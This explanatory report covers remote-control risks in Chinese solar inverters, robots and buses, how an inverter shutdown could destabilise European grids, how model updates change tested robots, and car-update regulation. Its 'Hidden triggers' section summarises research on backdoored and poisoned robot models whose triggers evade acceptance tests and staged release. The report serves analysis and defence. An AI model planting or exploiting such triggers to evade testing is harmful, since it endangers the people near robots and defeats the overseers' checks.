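Other countries then checked their own fleets. Britain's investigation, completed in January 2026, agreed that remote disabling was technically possible but found no evidence of sabotage, according to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. In May the transport secretary wrote that England's roughly 600 Yutong buses receive their updates in a garage, not remotely, as Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) records. Singapore's transport authority said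 its twenty Yutong buses had no OTA capability. Yutong can evidently supply buses with or without it, so bus buyers have more say over remote updates than owners of home inverters do.

### Inverters and robots that outsiders could reach

In November 2025, the security firm Jakkaru told the Chinese manufacturer AP Systems that an outsider could take over one of its microinverters over the internet. About 100,000 vulnerable devices were online, including some that the electronics company Anker sells under its own brand. An attacker could have switched off many at once or installed malicious firmware, which Jakkaru demonstrated in a test. A properly enforced signature check should have stopped that firmware, so the inverters presumably had none or a faulty one.

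AP Systems estimated that the repair would take about three months because it also had to change its servers. Jakkaru published the findings on 4 March 2026. AP Systems told pv magazine (*AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters*) that it had completed the update and that each device now has its own credentials. Jakkaru's managing director, Marlon Starkloff, estimated that the work would have taken three days without AI and took about an hour with it.

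At 800 watts each, the German limit for balcony systems, 100,000 microinverters would supply 80 megawatts. That is small for Europe's grid, but AP Systems is a small vendor compared with Huawei or Sungrow. There has also been a real attack on solar equipment in Poland, which pv magazine calls the first massive cyberattack on Europe's solar infrastructure.

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums while trying to steer a new DJI Romo with a game controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that DJI's servers treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal could watch through their cameras and, according to TechRadar, control them. This access involved data and remote commands, not new firmware, so firmware signature checks on the robots would not have prevented it.

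DJI said it had found the flaw itself in late January 2026 and issued automatic updates on 8 and 10 February. Keller reports that the first measures left gaps and that DJI permanently closed the access by 11 February, after Azdoufal and the technology site The Verge reported it. Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums* mentions other flaws that remained after those updates, including a way to view video without the PIN.

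The US government cited this case in July 2026 when it stopped authorizing new foreign-produced robots. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the robots "inside American homes" in one passage and in homes worldwide in another. The robots were in 24 countries, so the number in the United States must have been well below 7,000.

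The same determination cites two findings from 2025 about walking robots. In September, researchers published a flaw in robots from the Chinese company Unitree that let an attacker take over one robot and search for others nearby, so an attack might spread from robot to robot. A report in April described a possible pre-installed back door in four-legged robots, which gave remote access to the camera and full control. Separately, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics found that Unitree's G1 humanoid sends audio, video and location data to servers linked to China every five minutes without the user's consent, according to Forkast. These transfers are a privacy problem and prove that the robot connects to those servers, but they don't show that it accepts commands from them.

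These findings concern flaws and access, and none documents an attacker disabling customers' robots. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that the FCC named no confirmed active campaign against robots or inverters already in use.

### The undocumented radios

On 14 May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had taken apart some Chinese solar inverters and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. One of its two sources said experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Utilities usually put a firewall between their inverters and the internet. A hidden radio would bypass that firewall and the kind of isolation that Ruter is building.

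Both sources were anonymous and would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. In the full story, which TechCentral carried, the US energy department neither confirmed nor denied the finding. It said that manufacturers often fail to document what their products can do, and that such functions "may not have malicious intent". China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called the smearing of China's infrastructure achievements.

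The radios may be undocumented support links, which are common in industrial devices. But a support radio still gives someone remote access, so the maker's intention matters less to a grid operator than whether the device has a radio and who can use it.

The US had an obvious opportunity to publish more when it listed foreign-produced inverters in July 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that the determination behind the listing warns that foreign inverters could be exploited to cut off power or give foreign governments remote access. These warnings describe what might happen and do not supply the names or numbers missing from the Reuters report. The Reuters report gives buyers a reason to open up and inspect their own equipment, but it is too vague to count against any particular manufacturer.

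### Has a government ordered a shutdown abroad?

None of these cases shows a government ordering a vendor to disable civilian devices in another country. The closest case is the Bundesnetzagentur's position on Deye's microinverters, but that regulator was acting publicly, for safety reasons, on devices in Germany. Deye's other shutdown seems to have had a commercial motive. In Melitopol, the dealer seems to have been protecting its own property, and the reports mention no order from Kyiv or Washington.

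This is fairly weak evidence that it will not happen. A state with this power would have good reason to save it for a serious conflict, since using it once would lead other countries to disconnect the vendor's devices. An order might also be secret. In the Deye case, the devices visibly stopped and the vendor answered journalists' questions, yet outsiders still cannot tell whether it sent a command. If a vendor disabled devices on a government's instructions and blamed a failed authorization check, owners would see much the same message on screen.

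## What could a simultaneous inverter shutdown do to a power grid?

Continental Europe's grid could probably survive the sudden loss of 3 gigawatts of solar power, because it keeps about that much power in fast reserve. A sudden loss of 10 gigawatts would exceed the reserve, and automatic systems would cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Smaller losses can also be dangerous if the grid's voltage is already hard to control. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, which was not an attack, began with the loss of about 2 gigawatts.

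### Why the frequency falls

Power lines store almost no electricity, so generators and batteries have to supply as much as customers use at every moment. In conventional power stations, heavy machines spin in step with the grid's alternating current, which has a frequency of 50 hertz in Europe. If some supply disappears, the remaining machines at first make up the difference from the energy of their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Their resistance to sudden changes in speed is called inertia. Ordinary solar inverters have no spinning mass, so a grid that runs mainly on solar power tends to have less inertia.

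The stored kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the frequency, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of the energy. This gives the initial rate at which the frequency falls:

rate of frequency change = (lost power × nominal frequency) / (2 × stored kinetic energy)

Suppose, for illustration, that the rotating machines on continental Europe's grid hold 1,000 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy. If 3 gigawatts of generation shut down, the frequency starts to fall by 3 × 50 / (2 × 1,000) = 0.075 hertz per second. If 10 gigawatts shut down, it starts to fall by 0.25 hertz per second. If each home system is producing 5 kilowatts, 600,000 of them would have to shut down to remove 3 gigawatts, and 2 million to remove 10 gigawatts.

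### What the reserves can cover

Goerke, Märtz and Baumgart, in *Who Controls Your Power Grid?*, put the fast reserve at 3 gigawatts. It responds automatically, in proportion to the fall in frequency, and is fully in use once the frequency is 0.2 hertz too low. Providers have up to 30 seconds to reach full power. A second reserve takes up to 30 seconds to start and another five minutes to reach full power, so it is no help in the first moments.

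The fast reserve could just cover a loss of 3 gigawatts. After a loss of 10 gigawatts, the grid would still be 7 gigawatts short with the reserve at full power. At 0.25 hertz per second, the frequency would fall from 50 to 49 hertz in four seconds. The real fall would be somewhat slower, because part of the reserve responds within seconds and many motors draw less power as they slow down.

At 49 hertz, European rules call for load shedding, in which automatic switches disconnect blocks of customers. If demand were 300 gigawatts, disconnecting a little over 2% of it would cover the missing 7 gigawatts. Millions of people could lose power, but most of the continent would keep it. Load shedding works less well at noon in a neighbourhood full of solar roofs, because disconnecting it may also cut off power the roofs are supplying to the grid. If the frequency falls to 47.5 hertz, the remaining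 inverters also disconnect, as their grid settings require.

A 2023 event suggests this example is somewhat pessimistic. Two French nuclear plants shut down at once and Europe lost 2.66 gigawatts, but the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, according to DNV's study for SolarPower Europe. At that frequency the fast reserve would have supplied only about 1.8 gigawatts, so other generators and slowing motors must have covered the rest.

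### How many devices an attacker would need

Goerke and colleagues take their threshold from a 2017 model, in which an attacker controlling 4.5 gigawatts could push Europe's grid frequency below 49 hertz, depending on demand at the time. They divide 4.5 gigawatts by 8 kilowatts, the typical peak power of a German home system, and get 563,000 inverters, only 3.9% of the rooftop systems expected in Germany by 2030.

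This assumes that every system is producing its full rated power. For electric cars, Goerke and colleagues do correct for actual use. They calculate that 331,000 charging cars would be enough, but an attacker would need to control about 1.65 million because at most a fifth of cars charge at the same time. A similar correction would raise the number of solar inverters needed to 900,000 if each produced 5 kilowatts, or 4.5 million if each produced 1 kilowatt on a dull day. Home batteries are more useful to an attacker because switching one from supplying power to drawing it has twice the effect of turning it off.

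In *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (2025), Hui, Karumba and colleagues object that such estimates ignore inertia and treat the reserve as fixed. They used a year of market data from one Australian state, where rooftop solar sometimes meets about 75% of midday demand. The state sizes its reserve for accidents such as the failure of a large generator, and both reserve and inertia tend to be low when the sun is high.

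In the simulations, losing only about 0.2 gigawatts at a vulnerable hour triggered load shedding within roughly 4 to 9 seconds. In one case, that was an eighth of the state's rooftop solar output at the time. But the loss was just 10% larger than the reserve, and the first step of the state's load-shedding scheme disconnects 15% of demand, which would probably stop the fall in frequency. The results therefore point more to a partial outage than to a statewide blackout.

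The speed of a power loss matters as much as its size. In March 2021, a bank of clouds cut rooftop solar output in Western Australia by about 0.3 gigawatts, a larger loss than in the simulated attacks. But the loss took a few minutes, and the frequency fell only to 49.5 hertz. Grids manage without solar power every night because operators have started other power stations by then. An attack at noon would give them no time to do so.

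Hui and colleagues also found that a model trained on weather and market data could accurately predict the vulnerable hours. They acknowledge that the inertia of customers' own machines is hard to estimate, that someone might detect the preparations, and that operators would disconnect the compromised inverters after the first attack. A faulty update could cause a similar shutdown without an attacker, but it would be less likely to hit at the worst hour.

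Attackers could turn on car chargers and other heavy loads instead of turning off supply. *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) reports earlier findings that load shedding can prevent a large blackout after a single sudden change in demand, although the grid might still split into separate parts. It also describes a more severe attack, in which the attacker monitors the grid's frequency and keeps adjusting the load in response. An attacker could do this with continuous remote control, but not with a kill switch that works only once.

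### Voltage can fail first

All of continental Europe shares one grid frequency, but voltage varies from place to place. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Inverters can supply reactive power, which raises the local voltage, or absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Someone who controls their settings can therefore disturb the grid without switching them off.

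DNV's best-known finding is that a targeted compromise of 3 gigawatts could have "significant implications" for Europe's grid. The concern seems to be mainly about voltage. DNV simulated power flows in one region with fast-growing solar capacity, and then the frequency of the whole continental grid. It judged the grid "quite resilient" to sudden losses of generation, but was more worried that many inverters might switch together between supplying and absorbing reactive power, causing voltage swings that might make other generators disconnect. DNV could not determine how well existing controls would limit this. The public version omits the detailed assumptions and results, so outsiders cannot check where the 3-gigawatt threshold comes from or whether it applies everywhere in Europe.

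*Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail for a much smaller grid, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The researchers found 66,379 solar devices worldwide that anyone could reach over the internet, at least 11,826 of them associated with known security flaws. On Oahu they identified 571 exposed and vulnerable devices, with a combined capacity of 41.1 megawatts.

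They then calculated the worst settings an attacker could choose for these inverters, using a synthetic model of Oahu's grid. The voltage fell more than 10% below normal at 18 of the grid's 37 connection points, and 6 of 89 lines were overloaded. This is an upper bound for one island, and the same 41 megawatts would hardly matter to continental Europe's grid. But the scan counts only devices directly exposed to the internet, and a vendor can also reach inverters behind home routers.

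### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025) reported that a Spanish government committee had ruled out a cyberattack. A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, and its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes it as Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

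The voltage in Spain had been varying noticeably since 10:30. Grid operators calmed oscillations with measures that raised the voltage further. At 12:32:57, generators near Granada disconnected, removing 355 megawatts. The grid lost another 727 megawatts 19 seconds later, and 928 more a second after that. The total loss of about 2 gigawatts was well within Europe's fast reserve.

But many of these generators had also been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage up and made others disconnect. Spain's renewable plants generally adjusted their reactive power according to their own output rather than the grid's voltage. Some conventional plants did not provide the voltage control expected of them. Operators had to connect other voltage-lowering equipment by hand and ran out of time before they had connected all of it.

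Two seconds after the third loss, the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Load shedding, which is designed for a shortage of power, started but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. More inertia would not have kept the peninsula in step either, according to the panel's report, as quoted in the UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

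Hui and colleagues left voltage attacks out of their simulations because these often cause only local instability. In Spain, a local voltage problem spread to two countries in less than half a minute. An attacker might be able to start a similar collapse with less than 3 gigawatts, but only if the grid was already unstable or the attacker controlled enough inverters in the right places to destabilize it. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, which is evidence against the idea that one regional collapse would bring down the continent's grid.

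Some small solar systems also disconnected during the blackout, according to data from one inverter company. The panel recommends better voltage control by generators and better settings for determining when they disconnect. Both changes would make an accidental repeat less likely, but they would also make the grid depend more on inverter settings, and therefore on whoever can change them.

### Installed capacity and controllable power

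The most alarming figures describe installed capacity, the most that equipment could produce in ideal conditions. Podewils of the European manufacturers' lobby, quoted in PV Tech's *ESMC calls for restriction of remote access to PV inverters from China*, compares the more than 200 gigawatts of solar capacity that uses Chinese inverters to more than 200 nuclear power plants. Sadot, in *The real cybersecurity debate around chinese inverters is only just beginning*, puts the installed Chinese capacity at over 300 gigawatts. But solar panels, unlike nuclear plants, can't run at full power all night, and a shutdown would remove only the power they were producing at the time.

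The table roughly estimates how much power each vendor could switch off at one moment. It multiplies each vendor's shipments by 65%, Europe's average rooftop share, and by 70%, the share of rooftop systems that DNV assumes are online. It leaves out large plants, which manufacturers usually cannot reach directly. For illustration, it assumes output of 60% of capacity at a sunny midday and 10% at an overcast one.

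| Vendor | Shipped to Europe, 2015–2023 (GW) | Rooftop capacity online (GW) | Output at a sunny midday (GW) | Output at an overcast midday (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 114 | 52 | 31 | 5 |
| Sungrow | 54 | 25 | 15 | 2.5 |
| SMA | 30 | 14 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Growatt | 13 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

Only the last two columns describe power that a vendor could remove at once. Their figures are probably too high for vendors that sell mostly to large plants. They also include countries such as Britain, whose grid has its own frequency, and devices that owners have since replaced, but they leave out everything shipped after 2023. Solar output would be zero at night, although a vendor could still control any batteries connected to its inverters.

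The critics are therefore right that the headline figures exaggerate the danger, and on an overcast day only Huawei would exceed 3 gigawatts. But an attacker can wait for a sunny day, when Huawei and Sungrow could each remove more than 10 gigawatts, even after all these deductions.

Splitting the market among many vendors helps protect against hackers, who would have to break into each company separately. It offers less protection against a government with authority over several vendors, which could order them to shut down their inverters. The likelihood of such an order is disputed. The Dutch government considers a problem very unlikely, but berthub.eu's *The gigantic and unregulated power plants in the cloud* criticizes it for giving no reasons while 15 gigawatts in the Netherlands are under remote control.

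Firewalls at large plants limit what the manufacturer can do, but they don't always keep intruders out. DNV's assessors found default passwords "very common" at plants of every size. According to Sadot, intruders in the Polish attack of December 2025 compromised 30 solar plants through flaws in the systems used for secure remote access. Sadot argues that banning Chinese inverters would not have prevented this. *GRID-MRI* (2026), which bases its scenarios on that attack, assumes that an intruder could force six plants to disconnect by disrupting their communications, removing 1,115 megawatts from a simulated grid. Such an attack could work even if the plants' inverters were secure.

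### Getting the power back

After the Iberian blackout, restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that experts considered this very fast for an outage of that size. Operators could probably restore most supply after an attack on inverters too, since other power stations already supply the grid at night. Fuel costs would rise, and on sunny afternoons operators would need power stations that are normally idle then.

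Repairing the inverters could take much longer. If malicious firmware had disabled their update function, technicians might have to visit hundreds of thousands of homes. If the inverters still worked but had dangerous settings, they could disturb the voltage again as operators reconnected each neighbourhood. A corrective update would be the quickest remedy, but it would need the vendor's help.

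## How can a new AI model change a robot that has already been tested?

A new AI model can make a robot better at one task and worse at another, and nobody can tell which by reading the changes. The maker has to test the robot again, and ruling out rare accidents takes tens of thousands of hours. Gradual release and quick rollback limit the damage from a bad model. A separate safety controller can protect people even when everyone wrongly believes the model is safe, as long as the same update cannot alter the controller.

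### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's latest VLA models control Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

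The model converts the images and the instruction into numbers and combines them with its weights. The weights are numbers that training adjusted until the model's output resembled recorded examples of such tasks. The model then outputs a short series of movements, such as target positions for each joint over the next fraction of a second. Simpler software turns these targets into motor currents, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

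For longer jobs, DeepMind adds a second model that divides the job into steps, passes them to the VLA model and tracks whether each step worked. Updating either model can change what the robot does.

Large models need more computing power than a battery-powered robot can easily carry. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report on DeepMind's first version, describes running most of the model in a data centre and a small part on the robot. The data centre responded in under 160 milliseconds, and the whole cycle from image to movement took about 250 milliseconds. The robot therefore responds to where things were when the camera took the picture, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about 35 centimetres during that cycle. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) tries to reduce this problem. DeepMind also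 offers a smaller model that runs entirely on the robot, for places where the connection is slow or missing.

Where the model runs also affects who can refuse an update. If it runs on the robot, a new model arrives as a file, so the robot can check the file's signature and the owner might be able to delay installing it. If it runs in a data centre, the company replaces it there, and the robot's behaviour can change without a download or a new version number.

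### How three makers update their robots

Spot, a four-legged inspection robot from the US company Boston Dynamics, gets new AI models both through software updates and through changes in the cloud. An ordinary software update delivered a learned model that helps control how Spot walks. A different model examines the photos Spot takes and answers questions such as whether a door is open. According to Boston Dynamics' *AIVI-Learning Now Powered by Google Gemini Robotics*, the company keeps changing this model in the cloud, and customers don't have to install anything. By 8 April 2026 it had moved every enrolled customer to a model built on Google's Gemini.

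After a bad update to the inspection model, Spot might stop detecting spills, though it would not fall over. The announcement presents automatic improvement as a benefit, which it usually will be, but offers customers no way to stay on the old model. Automatic updates also mean Google's work can now affect a robot that Google neither made nor sold.

NEO is a home robot from 1X, priced at $20,000 or $499 a month, with first deliveries planned for 2026. According to 1X, it has an onboard computer for its AI and connects over Wi-Fi and 5G. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise in *NEO Home Robot* that it "grows in abilities with every software update". If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, which also helps the robot learn.

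A remote operator can make the robot do something new without any update. AiNews' *1X's NEO Home Robot Launches* reports that owners must consent to each remote session and can end it at any time, and that lights on the robot change colour while a person is controlling it. These protections are sensible, but they presumably depend on software that 1X can update, so the owner has to trust 1X to keep them in place.

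Much cheaper humanoids also support OTA updates. The Chinese company Unitree sells one from $3,930, and its whole R1 series supports the updates, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026).

### A change that nobody can read

When programmers fix firmware, they can compare the old and new source code line by line and describe the changes to customers. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*, for example, explain that version 4.1.1 adds a function whose absence had broken a sample program, and warn that some badly named extensions cannot be uninstalled through the web portal. A tester can use a list like this to decide what to retest. The list may be incomplete or dishonest, but the maker is able to write a good one.

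Engineers usually improve an AI model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. This slightly changes millions or billions of numbers, called weights. A computer can list every change, but no single weight stands for "hold the cup upright" or "keep away from children", so the maker has to run the new model to find out what it does differently. Some methods change only a small share of the weights, which makes the download smaller but the changes no easier to understand.

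Because all of a model's skills share the same weights, training it on one task can damage its performance on others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In an extreme example from *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), researchers took a general model that could answer questions about pictures and fine-tuned it only on recordings of robot movements. Its score on a standard yes-or-no test of recognizing objects in images fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers rather than misjudged every picture. The test did not measure how well a robot performed its tasks.

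The usual remedy is to mix general data, such as captioned images, into the robot training. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes this as the most common effective strategy, but finding the right mixture takes many training runs and tests on real robots. In the *TwinBrainVLA* experiment, mixing general and robot data in equal parts did not prevent the loss.

Researchers disagree about how easily robots forget physical skills. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting when a model learned from one set of real-world demonstrations after another. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, as its title indicates. The training method probably explains much of the difference. In the first study, replaying old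 examples during training kept performance high across tasks, and the paper cites work that avoided forgetting by letting the robot learn from its own attempts. Makers can therefore often prevent forgetting, but a customer told only that a new model has arrived cannot know whether they did.

### Hidden triggers

Someone who controls the training can also add a behaviour triggered only by a particular sight, phrase or situation. This resembles the hidden shutdown date that DNV describes for inverters, except that there is no line of code to find.

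*TMT* (2026) proposes a way to detect such triggers while a robot is running and illustrates three of them. In a simulation, a robot arm was supposed to put a can of soup and tomato sauce in a basket. With one compromised model, a white patch in view made the arm move away from the food. A second model made it pick up and carry a box labelled as toxic. With the third, a trigger that included a red dot made the gripper open in the middle of the task.

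Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something specific. *AttackVLA* (2025) counted an attack as successful only if the robot carried out the attacker's chosen sequence of actions exactly. The attack succeeded 81.5% of the time on one set of simulated tasks and 75.17% on another. Without the trigger that set off the attack, the compromised models performed normally.

A year later, *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) achieved similar results by tampering with 1% of the training examples. Across four robot models, each tested on four sets of tasks, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen behaviour 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method. With the earlier methods, the robot often failed at its original task without doing what the attacker wanted.

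The attack is harder than the 1% figure suggests, because the method also changes how the model learns from the tampered examples so that the normal ones don't outweigh them. That requires control over the training process, which a vendor or an intruder in its systems would have, but someone who only slipped bad examples into a public dataset would not.

A trigger doesn't have to be visible. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), language models controlled robots, and the attack began after the robot had taken 20 steps. It worked in every trial except one, in which the robot started so close to the door that it left the room before step 20. Without the trigger, the robots still completed their ordinary tasks in most trials, often nine or ten out of ten. A buyer running a normal acceptance test would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

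### How long does a test have to last?

Suppose a robot has a serious failure λ times per hour on average, and that failures are independent. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λn = 3. So if a test lasts n hours without a serious failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour.

Testers need about 30,000 hours without a failure to show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 hours. A single robot working ten hours a day would take more than eight years to reach that total, while a fleet of 500 would take six days.

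Few makers have 500 robots to spare for testing. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes an internal fleet of Spots that together walk over 2,000 hours a week, indoors and outdoors, on stairs and in simulated weather. The table compares a fleet of that size with the 500 robots.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | 500 robots, ten hours a day | Fleet running 2,000 hours a week |
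|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | Less than a day | 1.5 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 6 days | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 60 days | Almost 3 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 | 600 days | 29 years |

A new model restarts the count of test hours. DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced its successor on 10 November, just under 15 weeks later. A maker that used each version and tested it on a fleet like Boston Dynamics' would finish ruling out a failure rate of one per 10,000 hours at about the time the next version came out.

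A robot that is safe enough can also fail the test. If its true rate is one failure in 20,000 hours, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 hours without a failure. After a single failure, the testers need about 47,000 hours in total to reach the same conclusion.

For common problems, comparing failure rates makes more sense than waiting for a perfect run. Before Spot had its learned walking model, it went hundreds of hours between falls on average. If the average was 500 hours, a fleet running 2,000 hours a week would record about 16 falls in four weeks. A new model that fell 25% more often would cause about 20, which is well within normal variation, so even a month of testing could miss the difference.

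All these figures assume that the test resembles the robot's real work. Testing 500 robots in one warehouse for six days provides as many hours as testing one robot for eight years, but the robots won't go through a winter and may not encounter any children. The formula also doesn't account for hidden triggers, because a robot programmed to fail on a certain date will have a perfect record until then.

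### Can the old model's record count for the new one?

Starting from zero after every update seems wasteful, especially if the new model behaves almost exactly like the old one. Suppose the old model ran for 100,000 hours without a serious failure, and the maker counts each of those hours as a fifth of an hour for the new model. The new model then starts with 20,000 hours and needs only 10,000 more to reach 30,000. But the formula provides no basis for choosing one fifth. If the new model can no longer handle stairs properly, the old model's hours on stairs should not count at all.

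The maker can better support the claim that earlier tests still apply by giving both models the same recorded camera images and comparing the movements they command. If the commands agree in 99.9% of situations, the old model's record is good evidence for those situations. The other 0.1% could still contain most of the danger, so testers should spend most of their time there.

Boston Dynamics uses simulation to check that a new walking model for Spot improves on the scenarios that caused trouble and does no worse in hundreds of others that the robot already handles well. Engineers also recreate real falls in simulation and use them for either training or testing. This helps avoid repeating old mistakes, but a fall used in training is no longer an independent test of the model.

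Test results from one robot body also may not hold for another. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the company has not tested its models on every make of robot and that customers are responsible for using them safely. A robot maker that adopts a new DeepMind model therefore has to do much of the testing itself.

### Releasing a model gradually

In a staged release, the maker gives the new model to a few robots first, then to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Before Boston Dynamics released software that lets its Spot robot pass through doors, 18 customers tried it, and Spot went through about 2,500 doors, according to the company's *Beyond the Routine*. The company does not say how many attempts failed. Even if none did, the true failure rate could be as high as 1 in 830.

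Staged release is good at catching common faults before they affect the whole fleet, but much worse at catching rare ones. Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots working ten hours a day and gives a new model to 1% of them for a week. If the model causes one serious accident every 10,000 hours, the first group has a 50% chance of having none. In that case, the maker would release the model to the whole fleet, which would have about ten serious accidents a day.

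The maker can also run the new model alongside the old one. Both receive the same images, but only the old model controls the robot, and engineers examine the cases where the two disagree. This tests the new model in real homes and factories. The method works well for a model that inspects photos, because its answer does not affect the next photo, but less well for one that controls movement. If the new model would have turned left and the robot turns right, engineers cannot observe what would have happened after the left turn. Running both models also takes nearly twice the computing power, which may be too much for the robot's own computer.

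Rollback means returning to the old model when the new one is worse. It is fast if the robot kept a copy, and the old model's test record still applies if nothing else has changed. Rollback only helps once someone has noticed the problem, and it cannot undo an injury. Only the company that runs a cloud model can roll it back. An owner who dislikes the new model can complain or stop using the service.

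These methods offer little protection against a vendor that wants to cause harm. The vendor chooses which robots get the model first, and a trigger in the model can stay inactive until every robot has the update.

### A safety controller that the model cannot change

A separate safety controller does not depend on anyone knowing what the new model will do. It is a small computer with its own sensors and simple, fixed rules. For example, a laser scanner might measure the distance to the nearest person, and the controller would slow the robot when that person is within two metres and stop it when they are within half a metre. The model can send the motors any command, but the controller can override it.

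The controller's own test record remains valid when an update changes the model. Testers still have to check that the limits suit any new tasks, but they don't have to show again that the robot stops when someone walks in front of it. The controller also works against hidden triggers, since it limits a sabotaged movement in the same way as an ordinary mistake.

The planning model in DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can detect people nearby and stop the robot if someone comes too close. This is useful as an extra layer of protection, but a new version of the model could do this better or worse. DeepMind describes a similar feature in an earlier generation as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and recommends combining several kinds of protection because each has gaps.

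A safety controller has gaps too. It can limit speed, force and distance, but it cannot detect whether the robot is carrying soup or poison. A robot that leaves a stove on or films a bedroom may stay within every physical limit. The controller also depends on the walking software to stop a legged robot without a fall, and in Spot's case that software is partly learned.

The update service also must not be able to change the controller. If the vendor can change the controller's rules over the same connection and with the same signing key as the model, someone who steals that key can remove the limits and install a dangerous model in one update. Storing the rules in memory that can be changed only on site would prevent this, but a technician would then have to visit every robot to fix a mistake in the rules.

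## When does an update need fresh approval?

In Europe, a car update needs fresh approval if it changes something an authority has approved, and the carmaker is the first to judge whether it does. US carmakers don't need permission to send an update, but the US regulator can force a recall afterwards. For robots in Europe, rules that apply from January 2027 exempt changes the manufacturer planned, which could cover almost every update a vendor sends. The US medical device regulator also exempts planned changes, but only after it has approved the plan.

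### A driving update under UN Regulation 156

Before a new car model goes on sale in the EU, an authority examines an example of it and of parts such as the brakes and steering. This is called type approval. The manufacturer may then build any number of cars that match the approved one. That worked well while cars stayed as they left the factory. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, deals with cars whose software changes later. The EU has been phasing it in since July 2022. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from Britain's approval authority, the VCA, the latest stage began on 7 July 2026 and covers new complete vehicles whose makers change approved characteristics by software after registration.

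Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it on 10 April 2026, and Electrek (2026) reports that it falls under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. The approval was provisional and at first valid only in the Netherlands. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that such an approval starts an EU procedure for new technology. Drivers could let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and in November Tesla proposed to cut this to 10%.

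Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system before it can get a vehicle type approved. The system is a set of procedures for identifying which cars should get an update, checking that it suits them, protecting it from tampering and recording what changed. VCA audits these procedures by reading documents and interviewing staff. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time and can withdraw the certificate. It covers how the company handles updates in general, so the company can release many updates that no authority has examined.

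The manufacturer then has to assess each update. Under the original text from the UN (2021), it must consider whether the update changes any parameter used to approve a system, whether it adds or enables functions that were absent at approval, and whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". If none of these apply, the manufacturer can release the update and keep a record, which has to list the update's purpose, the systems it may affect and whether the company sought approval.

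If the update affects an approved property, the manufacturer notifies the authority. The authority can decide that the existing approval still covers the change, or it can demand a new test report and then extend the approval or refuse to. Regulation 156 contains this procedure for the updating process, and the regulations on steering, braking and driver assistance contain similar ones for those systems.

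The last element is a software identification number, called an RXSWIN. The X stands for a regulation's number, so R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to Regulation 79, on steering. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions each RXSWIN covers, with their hashes or similar check values. The RXSWIN has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval.

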